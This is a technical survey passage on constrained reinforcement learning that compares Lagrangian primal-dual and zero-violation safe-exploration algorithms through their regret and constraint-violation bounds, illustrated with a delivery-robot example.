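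Progress was slower for non-episodic problems, where the agent never returns to a fixed start after a bad stretch. Singh and colleagues bounded both expected regret and expected constraint violation by order $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ steps, assuming that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single group of states. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lowers the bound on signed violation to order $\sqrt T$, using the same duality argument that prevents negative regret from offsetting a large violation.

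## Lagrangian methods without cancellation between episodes

The plain primal-dual algorithm of 2020 keeps only signed violation small, because its policy and Lagrange multiplier keep each other oscillating around the solution instead of converging. Later Lagrangian methods remove this oscillation or limit its harm, and their bounds cover positive violation.

### Why the plain method circles

For the delivery robot, one can follow the plain method exactly. Only the choice at the junction matters, so the policy in shift $k$ is a single number $x_k$, the probability of going to the lobby. Suppose the robot already knows every expected value. The lobby then scores $4-4\lambda_k$ more than the corridor, and the expected cost exceeds the budget by $4x_k-2$ bumps. With $\theta_k = \log\frac{x_k}{1-x_k}$ for the log-odds of the lobby, the updates are

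$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta\,(4-4\lambda_k), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \big[\lambda_k + \eta\,(4x_k-2)\big]_+ .$$

Let the step size $\eta$ be 0.001. The robot starts by choosing the lobby or the corridor with equal probability, which is already the best policy, and the multiplier starts at 0. At that multiplier the lobby looks better, so the robot moves away from the optimum. The lobby probability climbs to 0.90, where the expected number of bumps is 6.6, before the multiplier reaches its correct value of 1. The probability then falls, but the robot stays over budget until it reaches one half, so the multiplier keeps rising, to about 2. This makes the corridor look far too attractive, and the lobby probability drops to 0.10. The multiplier falls back to 0, and after about 3,500 shifts the robot returns to its starting point.

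Over one circuit, the lobby probability averages one half and the multiplier averages 1, both correct. The signed violation is zero, but the positive violation is 2,000 bumps, or 0.56 per shift, and each further circuit adds another 2,000.

A combined distance from the solution shows why the motion does not die down:

$$\Phi_k = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_k) + \tfrac12(\lambda_k-\lambda^*)^2 .$$

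The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. In the limit of small steps, the robot's $\Phi$ stays at its starting value of 0.5. As the policy moves towards $\pi^*$, the Lagrange multiplier moves away from 1, and the two effects on $\Phi$ cancel. A quarter of a circuit later, the multiplier moves towards 1 while the policy moves away from $\pi^*$. A smaller step size slows the circling without shrinking it, and Müller and colleagues saw the same in their simulations.

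Many older theorems give their guarantee for a mixture, a policy drawn at random from all those played. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the user has to store every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so the policy drawn may violate it by a large amount. Averaging the parameters of the stored policies does not help, because the resulting policy does not have the mixture's guarantee. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the individual policies approach the optimum, so the user can keep the last one and discard the rest.

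### Damping the circle

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), by Ding, Wei and colleagues, introduced the remedy for problems with one constraint and a known model. Müller and colleagues extended it in 2024 to several constraints and to an agent that has to learn the model. They add two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi + \lambda\,(b-V_c^\pi) + \tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

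Here $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, the expected sum of $-\log\pi_h(a\mid s)$ along an episode, which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. The policy is chosen to maximise $L_\tau$ and the Lagrange multiplier to minimise it, so the entropy term makes the policy more random and the quadratic term pulls the multiplier towards zero. The weight $\tau$ sets the strength of both terms.

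The policy update keeps its exponential form, except that every action now earns a bonus of $-\tau\log\pi_k(a\mid s)$, which favours actions the policy has been neglecting. The price update becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big[(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c^{\pi_k}-b)\big],$$

where the clipping keeps the price between 0 and a cap $\lambda_{\max}$. In the robot's case, each update first shrinks both $\theta_k$ and $\lambda_k$ by the factor $1-\eta\tau$ and then moves them as before. This is friction, and it turns the circle into an inward spiral. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\eta=0.001$, the distance falls by at least 0.01 percent per shift, apart from a small error due to the step size, so most of it is gone after 10,000 shifts, or about three circuits.

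The regularization also changes where the algorithm converges. The lobby probability now settles at 0.525 and the multiplier just under 1, with 5.1 expected bumps. At that point, the excess over the budget equals $\tau$ times the multiplier, because the excess raises the multiplier at each step by as much as the regularization lowers it. A smaller $\tau$ gives a more accurate answer but slows convergence.

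One technical obstacle is that the bonus $-\log\pi_k(a\mid s)$ grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. Ding and colleagues keep all probabilities above a floor, which requires solving a convex program at every update. Müller and colleagues instead multiply the bonus by the action's probability. The product stays bounded because the probability shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, and the policy update keeps its closed form.

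### From a shrinking distance to a bound

The proof has three steps. It measures $\Phi_k$ from the solution of the regularised problem, with a policy $\pi_\tau^*$ and a price $\lambda_\tau^*$, and sums the KL terms over all steps and over the states that $\pi_\tau^*$ visits. When the agent plans with optimistic estimates, the distance satisfies, with the size of the problem held fixed,

$$\Phi_{k+1} \;\le\; (1-\eta\tau)^k\,\Phi_1 \;+\; \tilde O\Big(\frac{\eta\,\lambda_{\max}^2}{\tau} + \eta\,\lambda_{\max}\sqrt k\Big).$$

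The last term comes from the unknown model. It has the same $\sqrt k$ dependence as in the optimistic methods because the agent's confidence intervals shrink at the same rate.

The next step converts distance into cost. If two policies are close in KL divergence, they choose similar actions and therefore have similar expected costs, but the difference in cost can be as large as the square root of the divergence. Adding the bias of the regularised solution gives

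$$\big[V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big]_+ \;\le\; \tau\lambda_{\max} \;+\; \frac{H^2/\rho+\tau H\log A}{\lambda_{\max}} \;+\; \sqrt{2H^3\,\Phi_k}\,.$$

A similar inequality without $\lambda_{\max}$ bounds the loss of reward. Both hold for each episode separately, so summing them bounds the positive parts.

Müller and colleagues choose $\tau = K^{-1/7}$, $\eta$ proportional to $K^{-5/7}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ proportional to $K^{1/14}$. After an initial phase, the largest part of $\Phi_k$ is then of order $K^{-1/7}$. Its square root, the term $\tau\lambda_{\max}$ and the term $1/\lambda_{\max}$ are all of order $K^{-1/14}$. Summing over $K$ episodes gives a bound of order $K^{13/14}$, which the paper rounds to $K^{0.93}$, on both positive-part regret and positive violation. The argument also shows that the last policy converges.

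The rate is very slow, since halving an error of order $K^{-1/14}$ takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. The paper describes the theorem's settings as overly pessimistic and uses hand-picked ones in its simulations. It also states that the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the problem, but the theorem's step size and cap both depend on the Slater margin $\rho$.

Much of the slowness comes from the growing cap. The 2024 proof could not rule out that the regularised price sits at the cap, where the balance between pull and push breaks down, so the cap had to grow with $K$. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh et al., 2026) uses the Slater condition to show that $\lambda_\tau^*$ is strictly below $2H\log(eA)/\rho$. With the cap fixed at this value, the bias is exactly $\tau\lambda_\tau^*$, as in the robot's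 case, and $\tau$ can be much larger for the same accuracy. The number of episodes that guarantees a last policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and of the budget drops from order $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-6}$, which differ by a factor of 100 million at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The new bound covers only the final policy, not the violation during learning. Its other factors are also enormous; for the robot, $(SA)^3H^{16}$ alone is about $10^{23}$. The bound is useful because it shows that a regularised method need not be as slow as the first proof suggested.

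Kitamura and colleagues had already improved on $K^{13/14}$ in 2024 with another regularised method, which achieves $K^{6/7}$ on both positive measures, according to Zuo and colleagues. Tran and colleagues describe the underlying result as a uniform-PAC (probably approximately correct) bound. It limits the number of inaccurate or infeasible policies to order $\varepsilon^{-7}$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once, and does not grow with the length of the run.

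### Choosing the price after seeing the policy

An algorithm can also prevent cancellation without damping. As the previous section explained, a bound on positive violation would need a Lagrange multiplier that is high in unsafe episodes and zero in the others. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, by Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, introduces CPD-PO, an algorithm that sets the multiplier in exactly this way.

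After each episode, CPD-PO computes an optimistic estimate of the expected cost of the policy it has just played. It sets the Lagrange multiplier for that episode to 0 if the estimate is within budget and to $(H+1)/\rho$ otherwise. Because the multiplier depends only on the policy just played, it cannot lag behind the policy as it does in the plain method. However, the rewards used to update the policy can now change abruptly from one episode to the next. CPD-PO therefore updates the policy with an existing algorithm for adversarial MDPs, in which losses may change arbitrarily. That algorithm guarantees that the total score of the policies played falls short of any fixed policy's by at most order $\sqrt K$.

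Leaving out estimation errors, the rest of the proof is short. Take $\pi^*$ as the fixed policy. It meets the budget, so no price can make its score lower than its reward. For the policies played, the price multiplies the excess only when there is one. The guarantee thus becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\Big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k} + \frac{H+1}{\rho}\big[V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big]_+\Big) \;\le\; \tilde O(\sqrt K).$$

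By duality, a policy can beat $\pi^*$ in reward by at most $H/\rho$ times its excess. The penalty is slightly larger than this bound, so no term of the sum is negative and the terms cannot cancel. Each term is at least the positive part of the reward loss and at least $1/\rho$ times the excess. Both positive measures are therefore of order $\sqrt K$, as they are for OptCMDP.

For the robot, the high value of the multiplier is 10.5. We combine this rule for setting the multiplier with the simple exponential update from the start of the section, again with $\eta=0.001$ and exact values. The log-odds of the lobby rise by 0.004 per shift while the robot is within budget, and fall by 0.038 per shift once the expected number of bumps exceeds 5. The robot still exceeds the budget repeatedly, but never by more than 0.004 bumps, compared with 1.6 for the plain method.

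CPD-PO needs $\rho$ as an input, and its violation bound has a large coefficient. Its analysis counts each state once per step, which gives the robot 60 states. The leading term of the bound is then about $680{,}000\sqrt K$, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with $1{,}700\sqrt K$ for OptCMDP. However, CPD-PO evaluates and updates policies state by state, so it remains practical when the linear program is too large to solve before every episode.

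Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, reach $\sqrt K$ by another route and without the Slater condition. Their algorithm, OMDPD, keeps a running total of the positive excesses only:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{k-1} + \alpha\,\big[\tilde V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big]_+ ,$$

where $\tilde V_c$ is the optimistic cost estimate and $\alpha$ a small constant. A cautious episode cannot reduce this total. The penalty on further excess is $\beta e^{\beta\lambda_k}$, with $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt K$. It therefore stays mild until the accumulated violation reaches the order of $\sqrt K$ and then rises exponentially.

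The same bounds hold when an adversary changes the costs in every episode, provided that the agent sees the full cost function after each episode and that the comparison policy meets the budget under every cost function. However, OMDPD is computationally demanding because it updates occupancy measures and has to solve two optimisation problems over the whole set of plausible occupancy measures in each episode.

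Zuo and colleagues list OMDPD's $\sqrt K$ bound as one on positive-part regret, but Zhu and colleagues define regret as a signed sum. When the costs are not adversarial, this difference does not affect the rate, because positive-part regret exceeds signed regret by at most $\lambda^*$ times the positive violation.

### A margin that shrinks in step with the errors

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, returns to the damped method and lowers violation much further. As in OptPess-PrimalDual, the agent aims at a stricter budget, $b-\epsilon_k$, and shrinks the margin $\epsilon_k$ over time. OptPess-PrimalDual needs only its total margin to exceed its total error, whereas FlexDOME needs the margin to cover the error in each episode, which is possible only because the damping makes each policy's error small.

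Its central inequality bounds both losses in episode $k$, once the margin has fallen to half of $\rho$:

$$\big[V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big]_+ \le H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k} + \tau_k H\log A + \frac{H}{\rho}\,\epsilon_k ,$$

$$\big[V_c^{\pi_k}-b\big]_+ \le \Big[H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k} + \frac{4H}{\rho}\,\tau_k - \epsilon_k\Big]_+ .$$

The margin adds to the loss of reward and subtracts from the excess cost. If $\epsilon_k$ is larger than the other two terms in the second line, the policy is within budget.

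Zuo and colleagues let the settings decay during the run, with $\eta_k = k^{-5/6}$ and $\tau_k = k^{-1/6}$. The error from the starting policy then shrinks like $k^{-1/2}$ and the error from finite steps like $k^{-1/3}$. The estimation error and the bias from damping shrink most slowly, both like $k^{-1/6}$. The margin must therefore also decay like $k^{-1/6}$, with a constant and a logarithmic factor large enough to keep it above them. Adding up the margins gives the regret bound of $K^{5/6}$. The positive violation is $\tilde O(1)$, meaning it grows at most like a power of $\log K$.

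As with OptPess-PrimalDual, the constant weakens the guarantee. The proof bounds the excess by $H$, its largest possible value, in every episode until the margin has fallen to half of $\rho$. There are on the order of $(H^3C_B)^3\log^{3/2}(H^3C_B)$ such episodes, where $C_B$ grows with the size of the problem. Even with $C_B$ set to 1, this is about $10^{13}$ shifts for the robot. Violation eventually almost stops accumulating, but the theorem does not guarantee that a run of realistic length will be safe.

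### How many unsafe episodes the bounds allow

Rates are easier to compare as numbers of episodes. If the positive violation is $V$, at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more. With a million episodes, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and all constants ignored, a bound of $K^{0.93}$ allows about 760,000 such episodes, which is hardly a guarantee. A bound of $K^{6/7}$ allows about 280,000, and $\sqrt K$ allows 2,000.

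At slow rates, the share of unsafe episodes falls very little as the run gets longer. At a rate of $\sqrt K$, the share is below 10 percent after 400 episodes. At $K^{13/14}$, reaching the same share takes $20^{14}$ episodes, which is more than $10^{18}$.

The uniform-PAC result of Kitamura and colleagues shows that the total can understate what a method guarantees. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a limit of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ allows at most 128 unsafe episodes, again ignoring constants, no matter how long the run is.

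These counts leave out episodes that exceed the budget only slightly. To bound the number of all episodes over budget, Müller and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a budget tightened by $\varepsilon$. An episode then breaks the true budget only if it exceeds the tighter one by more than $\varepsilon$. When the positive violation grows like $K^\alpha$, setting $\varepsilon = K^{(\alpha-1)/2}$ leaves at most $K^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ episodes over the true budget. For $\alpha = 1/2$ and a million episodes, that is about 32,000 episodes with a tightening of only 0.03. The tighter budget can reduce reward by up to a further $H\varepsilon/\rho$ per episode.

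### The last policy and the remaining trade-off

A small positive violation doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe. Suppose the robot always takes the lobby in shifts whose number is a perfect square, and tosses a fair coin in all other shifts. In a million shifts, it follows the lobby-only policy 1,000 times, going 2 bumps over budget each time, so its positive violation is 2,000, or $2\sqrt K$. Since a million is a perfect square, the last policy is one of those that are 2 bumps over budget.

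A user who wants a single policy can still draw one at random from the run. With $\sqrt K$ violation, a policy drawn after a million episodes has at most a 0.2 percent chance of exceeding the budget by half a bump or more, ignoring constants.

| Method | Regret | Positive violation | Guarantee for the last policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | $K^{13/14}$ | $K^{13/14}$ | Yes |
| Kitamura and colleagues | $K^{6/7}$ | $K^{6/7}$ | Yes |
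| CPD-PO | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | No |
| OMDPD | $\sqrt K$ (signed) | $\sqrt K$ | No |
| FlexDOME | $K^{5/6}$ | Nearly constant | Yes |

All three methods with a guarantee for the last policy use damping. Some of the fastest recent rates for the last policy apply to an easier problem, in which the values are known. The method of Lu and colleagues needs order $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ policy-gradient evaluations when it updates the policy and the multiplier together, and order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ when it nearly solves the damped problem for each multiplier before changing the multiplier. The comparable figure for Müller and colleagues is $\varepsilon^{-10}$. These figures count computations, so they can't be compared with the $\varepsilon^{-6}$ of Tran and colleagues, which counts episodes in an unknown environment.

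No method in the table combines $\sqrt K$ regret with a guarantee for the last policy. In damped methods, converting distance into cost involves a square root, which turns an estimation error of order $k^{-1/3}$ in $\Phi_k$ into one of order $k^{-1/6}$ in the cost. FlexDOME then needs a margin of the same size to keep violation down, which reduces its reward. Zuo and colleagues report that changing the decay rates alone cannot bring its regret down to $\sqrt K$. Whether a different algorithm or proof could do so remains open. For now, the choice of method depends on when violations cause harm. A robot that learns among people needs low violation throughout the run. If it instead learns in a simulator and then works with a fixed policy, the guarantee for the last policy is the one it needs.

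## Zero violation when a safe policy is known in advance

All the algorithms described so far can exceed the budget in their first episodes, including those whose total violation stays nearly constant. A robot that works among people from its first shift needs zero violation. The algorithms that achieve this start from a policy already known to be safe.

### What the learner has to know

The learner receives a policy $\pi^0$, the safe baseline policy, and a number $c^0$ such that

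$$V_c^{\pi^0} \le c^0 < b .$$

The difference $d = b - c^0$ is the baseline margin. Liu and colleagues assume that $c^0$ is the exact expected cost, but their proof needs only an upper bound on that cost. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) assumes only this bound. The Slater condition is weaker because it requires that a strictly safe policy exist, but not that the learner know one.

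The baseline margin $d$ cannot exceed the Slater margin $\rho$ and may be much smaller. If the delivery robot's baseline is to take the corridor every time, it incurs 3 bumps, and $d = \rho = 2$. An engineer might instead supply a policy that picks the lobby with probability 0.25, which incurs 4 bumps on average and gives $d = 1$, or with probability 0.475, which incurs 4.9 and gives $d = 0.1$.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) defends the assumption by arguing that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. If the engineer is sure that the baseline is strictly safe but does not know its cost, the learner can estimate that cost by running the baseline. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the learner repeats the baseline until the measured gap to the budget is at least three times the statistical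 error. It then sets $c^0$ to the measured cost plus this error, which preserves at least half of the true margin. The number of episodes needed grows like $\log K/d^2$.

Without a baseline, no algorithm can guarantee safety even in the first episode. Suppose there are two buildings that the robot cannot tell apart. In one, a shift in the lobby causes 9 bumps and a shift in the corridor causes 3, and in the other the numbers are reversed. The robot has no data before its first shift, so it goes to the lobby with the same probability $x$ in both buildings. Its expected number of bumps is $3+6x$ in one and $9-6x$ in the other. These add up to 12, so at least one is 6 or more, over the budget of 5. Knowing that a safe policy exists doesn't help the robot, because both buildings have one, with a Slater margin of 2.

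The obstacle extends beyond the first episode. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and colleagues that no algorithm can be safe in every round and still achieve sublinear regret without further information. This is true even for bandits, where an episode is a single action.

The margin must also be strictly positive. If $c^0$ equaled $b$, the learner could not try any action that the baseline never takes, because even a small chance of an untested action might push the expected cost over the budget.

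### Playing the baseline until the data support it

At first, the confidence intervals are so wide that even the baseline's pessimistic cost exceeds the budget. OptPess-LP, the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues, therefore plays the baseline $\pi^0$ as long as the baseline's pessimistic cost is at least $(b+c^0)/2$, halfway between its known cost $c^0$ and the budget $b$. Below that level, policies close to the baseline also have pessimistic costs within the budget. From then on, the algorithm plays the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all those whose pessimistic cost is at most $b$, which it finds by solving a linear program with about $SAH$ variables.

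DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), which Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, introduced, follows the same plan with a smaller penalty on costs. Its pessimistic cost is

$$\bar c_h(s,a) = \hat c_h(s,a) + \beta_h(s,a) + 2H\sum_{s'}\beta^p_h(s,a,s').$$

After the waiting period, DOPE solves

$$\max_{\pi,\ \tilde p\,\in\,B_k} V_{\bar r}^{\pi}(\tilde p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\bar c}^{\pi}(\tilde p) \le b ,$$

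where $\bar r$ is the estimated reward plus a bonus. As in OptCMDP, the planner chooses the transition model together with the policy, so it is optimistic about both the rewards and the model. Bura and colleagues write the cost penalty without the factor 2. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, include it, because two models in the confidence set can differ by twice the radius.

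It may seem unsafe to let the planner pick a favourable transition model, since the chosen policy only has to meet the budget under that model. The penalty on costs makes up for this. Let $p_k$ be the model that the planner chose. The expected cost of $\pi_k$ under the true model $p$ differs from its cost under $p_k$ by

$$V_c^{\pi_k}(p) - V_c^{\pi_k}(p_k) = \mathbb E_{p_k,\pi_k}\Big[\sum_{h}\sum_{s'}\big(p_h - p_{k,h}\big)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,V_{c,h+1}^{\pi_k}(s';p)\Big].$$

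At each step the two models disagree about the next state by at most $2\sum_{s'}\beta^p_h$ in total probability, and the cost still to come is at most $H$. The right-hand side is therefore at most the expected sum of the transition penalties. The other penalty, $\beta_h$, covers the error in the estimated costs. Together they give

$$V_c^{\pi_k}(p) \;\le\; V_{\bar c}^{\pi_k}(p_k) \;\le\; b .$$

The planner can compute the penalty exactly because the expectation is taken under the chosen model, not the true one. The argument holds in every episode as long as all the confidence intervals contain the true values.

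The size of the penalty determines how long the learner has to wait. OptPess-LP multiplies its radius by $1+HS$, which is 61 for the robot. DOPE uses a radius that depends on the variance of each transition,

$$\beta^p_h(s,a,s') = \sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,L}{n}} + \frac{14L}{3n},$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability of landing in $s'$, $n$ the number of visits and $L$ a logarithmic factor. The square root vanishes if the action has always led to the same state, as it does for the robot.

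Suppose the corridor is the baseline, the averages are exact, $K$ is 100 million and $\delta = 0.01$. OptPess-LP has to play the corridor for about 47 million shifts before the corridor's pessimistic cost falls below 4. In DOPE, that cost falls below 5 after about 190,000 shifts. Bura and colleagues also found in simulations that OptPess-LP kept choosing the baseline for long stretches.

When transitions are random, the smaller radius also removes a factor of $\sqrt S$ from the regret. The values of $\sqrt{\hat p}$ for the $S$ possible next states sum to at most $\sqrt S$, whereas OptPess-LP sums $S$ equal radii.

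### Why the reward bonus grows as $H/d$

The regret bounds of optimistic algorithms rely on the planner always being able to choose $\pi^*$. Pessimism about costs removes this guarantee, because $\pi^*$ usually uses the whole budget and any penalty added to its estimated cost makes it appear unsafe.

The proof replaces $\pi^*$ with a mixture that plays $\pi^*$ with probability $\alpha$ and the baseline otherwise. Let $e^*$ and $e^0$ be the most by which the pessimistic costs of $\pi^*$ and $\pi^0$ can exceed their true costs. The pessimistic costs are then at most $b+e^*$ and $b-d+e^0$, and the mixture meets the budget if

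$$\alpha\, e^* \le (1-\alpha)(d - e^0).$$

Choose $\alpha$ so that the two sides are equal. The mixture earns less than $\pi^*$ by at most $(1-\alpha)H$, since the baseline might earn nothing. Now suppose the reward bonus is $M$ times the cost penalty. The mixture then receives a total bonus of

$$M\big(\alpha e^* + (1-\alpha)e^0\big) = M(1-\alpha)\,d ,$$

which covers the loss if $M \ge H/d$. With this bonus, the planner can always find a policy that seems at least as good as $\pi^*$. (DOPE's bonus contains one more multiple of $\beta_h$ to cover the error in the estimated rewards.)

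If the learner knew how much reward the baseline earns, it could use the smaller ratio $(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi^0})/d$. This ratio also bounds the Lagrange multiplier, and in both cases it converts units of cost into units of reward. The robot's three possible baselines earn 10, 11 and 11.9 deliveries against an optimum of 12, and the ratio is 1 for each. A learner that does not know these values has to use $H/d$, which is 10, 20 and 200 respectively. A baseline close to the budget therefore makes the learner value unexplored actions far more than necessary.

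The bonus determines the regret, because the loss in an episode is at most the planner's overestimate of its own reward. Over $K$ episodes, the cost penalties along the agent's path add up to order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$. Multiplying this sum by $H/d$ gives DOPE's regret bound of $\tilde O(H^3S\sqrt{AK}/d)$.

### How long DOPE waits

The length of the waiting period follows from the same sum. The baseline satisfies the pessimistic constraint as soon as its penalties are small enough to fit within the margin, $e^0 \le d$. Suppose this has not happened after $K'$ episodes, all of them played with the baseline. Then the penalties exceeded $d$ in each of those episodes, so their sum exceeds $K'd$. But the sum of penalties over $K'$ episodes is at most of order $S\sqrt{AH^4K'}$, which gives

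$$K'd \;<\; \tilde O\big(S\sqrt{AH^4K'}\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad K' \;<\; \tilde O\Big(\frac{S^2AH^4}{d^2}\Big).$$

One factor of $H$ in the sum comes from the transition penalty and another from adding up $H$ steps. One factor of $\sqrt S$ comes from the possible next states and another from spreading the visits over $SA$ pairs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 720,000 shifts for the robot with $d=2$ and 288 million with $d=0.1$. The earlier figure for $d=2$, 190,000, is lower because the robot's moves are deterministic.

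After the wait, the learner can play policies other than the baseline $\pi^0$. Bura and colleagues show that a mixture of $\pi^*$ and $\pi^0$ then meets the pessimistic constraint and visits every state-action pair that $\pi^*$ visits, which lets the learner gather the data it needs to improve.

Yu and colleagues report a gap in this derivation. It relies on the baseline's penalty never growing, so that once the baseline satisfies the constraint, it always will. The counts $n$ never fall, but the radius also depends on the estimated probability $\hat p$, which can rise or fall. Suppose the agent has taken an action 1,000 times and always landed in the same state. If the next attempt leads to a different state, the estimated variance is no longer zero, and with $L=20$ the radius for each of the two states rises from 0.093 to 0.102. The planning problem could then be infeasible even after the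 waiting period has ended.

Yu and colleagues call this a minor issue and repair it. They replace the sum of radii over next states with an upper bound that depends only on the number of visits,

$$2\sqrt{\frac{S L}{n-1}} + \frac{14\,S L}{3(n-1)},$$

with a slightly different logarithm for $L$. This quantity cannot increase, and it has the same order as the worst case of the original sum, so the waiting period and the regret keep their rates.

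### Saving a factor of $\sqrt H$

DOPE's penalty is based on the assumption that a wrong guess about the next state could, at every step, change the remaining cost by as much as $H$. Yu and colleagues replace this assumption in DOPE+, which otherwise runs the same way.

Both models assign total probability 1 to the next states, so subtracting a constant from all the remaining costs does not change the error. Subtracting their mean leaves only the variation around it. The error at step $h$ is of order $\sqrt{S\,\mathrm{Var}_h/n}$, where $\mathrm{Var}_h$ is the variance of the expected remaining cost over the next state. The proof therefore needs a bound on the expected sum of these variances over an episode.

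By the law of total variance, the variances of the successive revisions add up to the variance of the final total. That total lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most of order $H^2$. Yu and colleagues prove a bound of $2H^2$ under any model in the confidence set, which is 800 for the robot. Bounding each variance separately by $H^2$ would give a sum of $H^3$, or 8,000. Since the penalty involves the square root of the sum, it shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

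The regret becomes

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}}{d} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{d^2}\Big),$$

and the waiting period falls to order $H^3S^2A/d^2$, shorter than DOPE's by a factor of $H$. When $d$ is a fixed fraction of $H$, the leading term is within a factor of $\sqrt S$ of the best possible rate for problems without constraints.

However, the penalty in the theorem includes a term of about $10^4H^2S^2$ times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. For the robot, this term alone would keep it out of the corridor for about 500 billion shifts. The result therefore shows how regret grows with episode length, but not that DOPE+ would leave its baseline sooner than DOPE on a small problem.

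### Mixing the baseline with a candidate

S-OPS (safe optimistic policy search), by Stradi and colleagues, has no waiting period. It also allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes, as when demand for deliveries shifts, but the distributions of costs and transitions must stay fixed. Regret then compares the learner with the single policy within budget that would have earned the most reward over all episodes.

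Before each episode, S-OPS computes a candidate policy. It shifts probability away from actions with high estimated losses and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the budget under optimistic costs. The candidate may be unsafe. The algorithm therefore computes an upper bound $w$ on its expected cost, using the highest plausible cost and the highest plausible visit probability for each state-action pair, and never more than $H$. If $w > b$, it plays the baseline for the whole episode with probability

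$$\lambda = \frac{w-b}{w-c^0}$$

and the candidate otherwise. This is the solution of $\lambda c^0 + (1-\lambda)w = b$, so the expected cost is within the budget even if the candidate is as bad as its bound. If $w \le b$, the algorithm simply plays the candidate. With several budgets it uses the largest $\lambda$ that any of them requires.

Suppose the budget is 5, the baseline costs 4 and the candidate's bound is 8. Then

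$$\lambda = \frac{8-5}{8-4} = 0.75 .$$

The robot plays the candidate in one shift out of four. If the baseline's cost is 4.9 instead, $\lambda$ rises to $3/3.1$, or about 0.97, and the robot plays the candidate in one shift out of 31. In the first episode the robot has no data, so the bound is $H=20$, and it plays the candidate with probability 1/16 in the first case and about 1/150 in the second. Exploration can therefore start in the first episode, but it is slow when the margin is small.

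The budget limits only the expected cost, so the robot in the first case can spend a quarter of its shifts on a policy that averages 8 bumps per shift and still have zero violation.

S-OPS also depends on the claimed baseline cost throughout the run. Suppose the baseline costs 4.5 instead of the claimed 4. It is still safe by itself, but mixing it with a candidate that costs 8 gives $0.75\times4.5 + 0.25\times8 = 5.375$, which is over the budget. DOPE relies on measured costs after its waiting period. Such an error might leave it without a feasible policy, but would not make an unsafe policy look safe.

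The original regret bound of S-OPS grows like $\sqrt K/\min\{d,d^2\}$. Zuo and Stradi improve it to $\sqrt K/d$ without changing how the algorithm selects or mixes its policies. Let $e_k$ be the amount by which the candidate's bound exceeds the budget in episode $k$. The mixing rule gives

$$\lambda_k\, d = (1-\lambda_k)\,e_k ,$$

so the number of times the learner plays the baseline is about $\frac1d\sum_k(1-\lambda_k)e_k$. The earlier proof bounded the sum of the $e_k$ without the weights $1-\lambda_k$. That sum can be large, because a rarely played candidate stays uncertain for a long time. The weights correct for this, since $1-\lambda_k$ is the probability that the learner plays the candidate and collects data about it. By the usual visit-count argument, the weighted sum grows only like $\sqrt K$.

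In the notation used for DOPE, the improved regret bound is

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3S\sqrt{AK}}{d} + \frac{H^4S^3A}{d}\Big).$$

The leading term is the same as DOPE's, although the rewards may now change arbitrarily.

### Finding a better baseline first

All the bounds so far get worse as $d$ shrinks, even if the problem has much safer policies than the one the engineer supplied. With a baseline that incurs 4.9 bumps, the robot has a margin of 0.1, while the corridor would give it a margin of 2. MA-OPS (margin-adaptive optimistic policy search), by Zuo and Stradi, searches for a policy with a larger margin and then uses it as the baseline for S-OPS. It does not require $\rho$ as an input.

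During the search, MA-OPS ignores reward. It looks for the policy and plausible transition model with the largest margin when costs take their lowest plausible values. This optimistic margin $\rho^+$ is at least $\rho$. The algorithm then evaluates the same policy with the highest plausible costs, which gives a bound $w$ and a guaranteed margin $\rho^- = b-w$. The search ends in either of two cases:

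- If $d \ge \rho^+/2$, the original baseline is good enough and the algorithm keeps it.
- If $\rho^- \ge \rho^+/2$, the new policy becomes the baseline.

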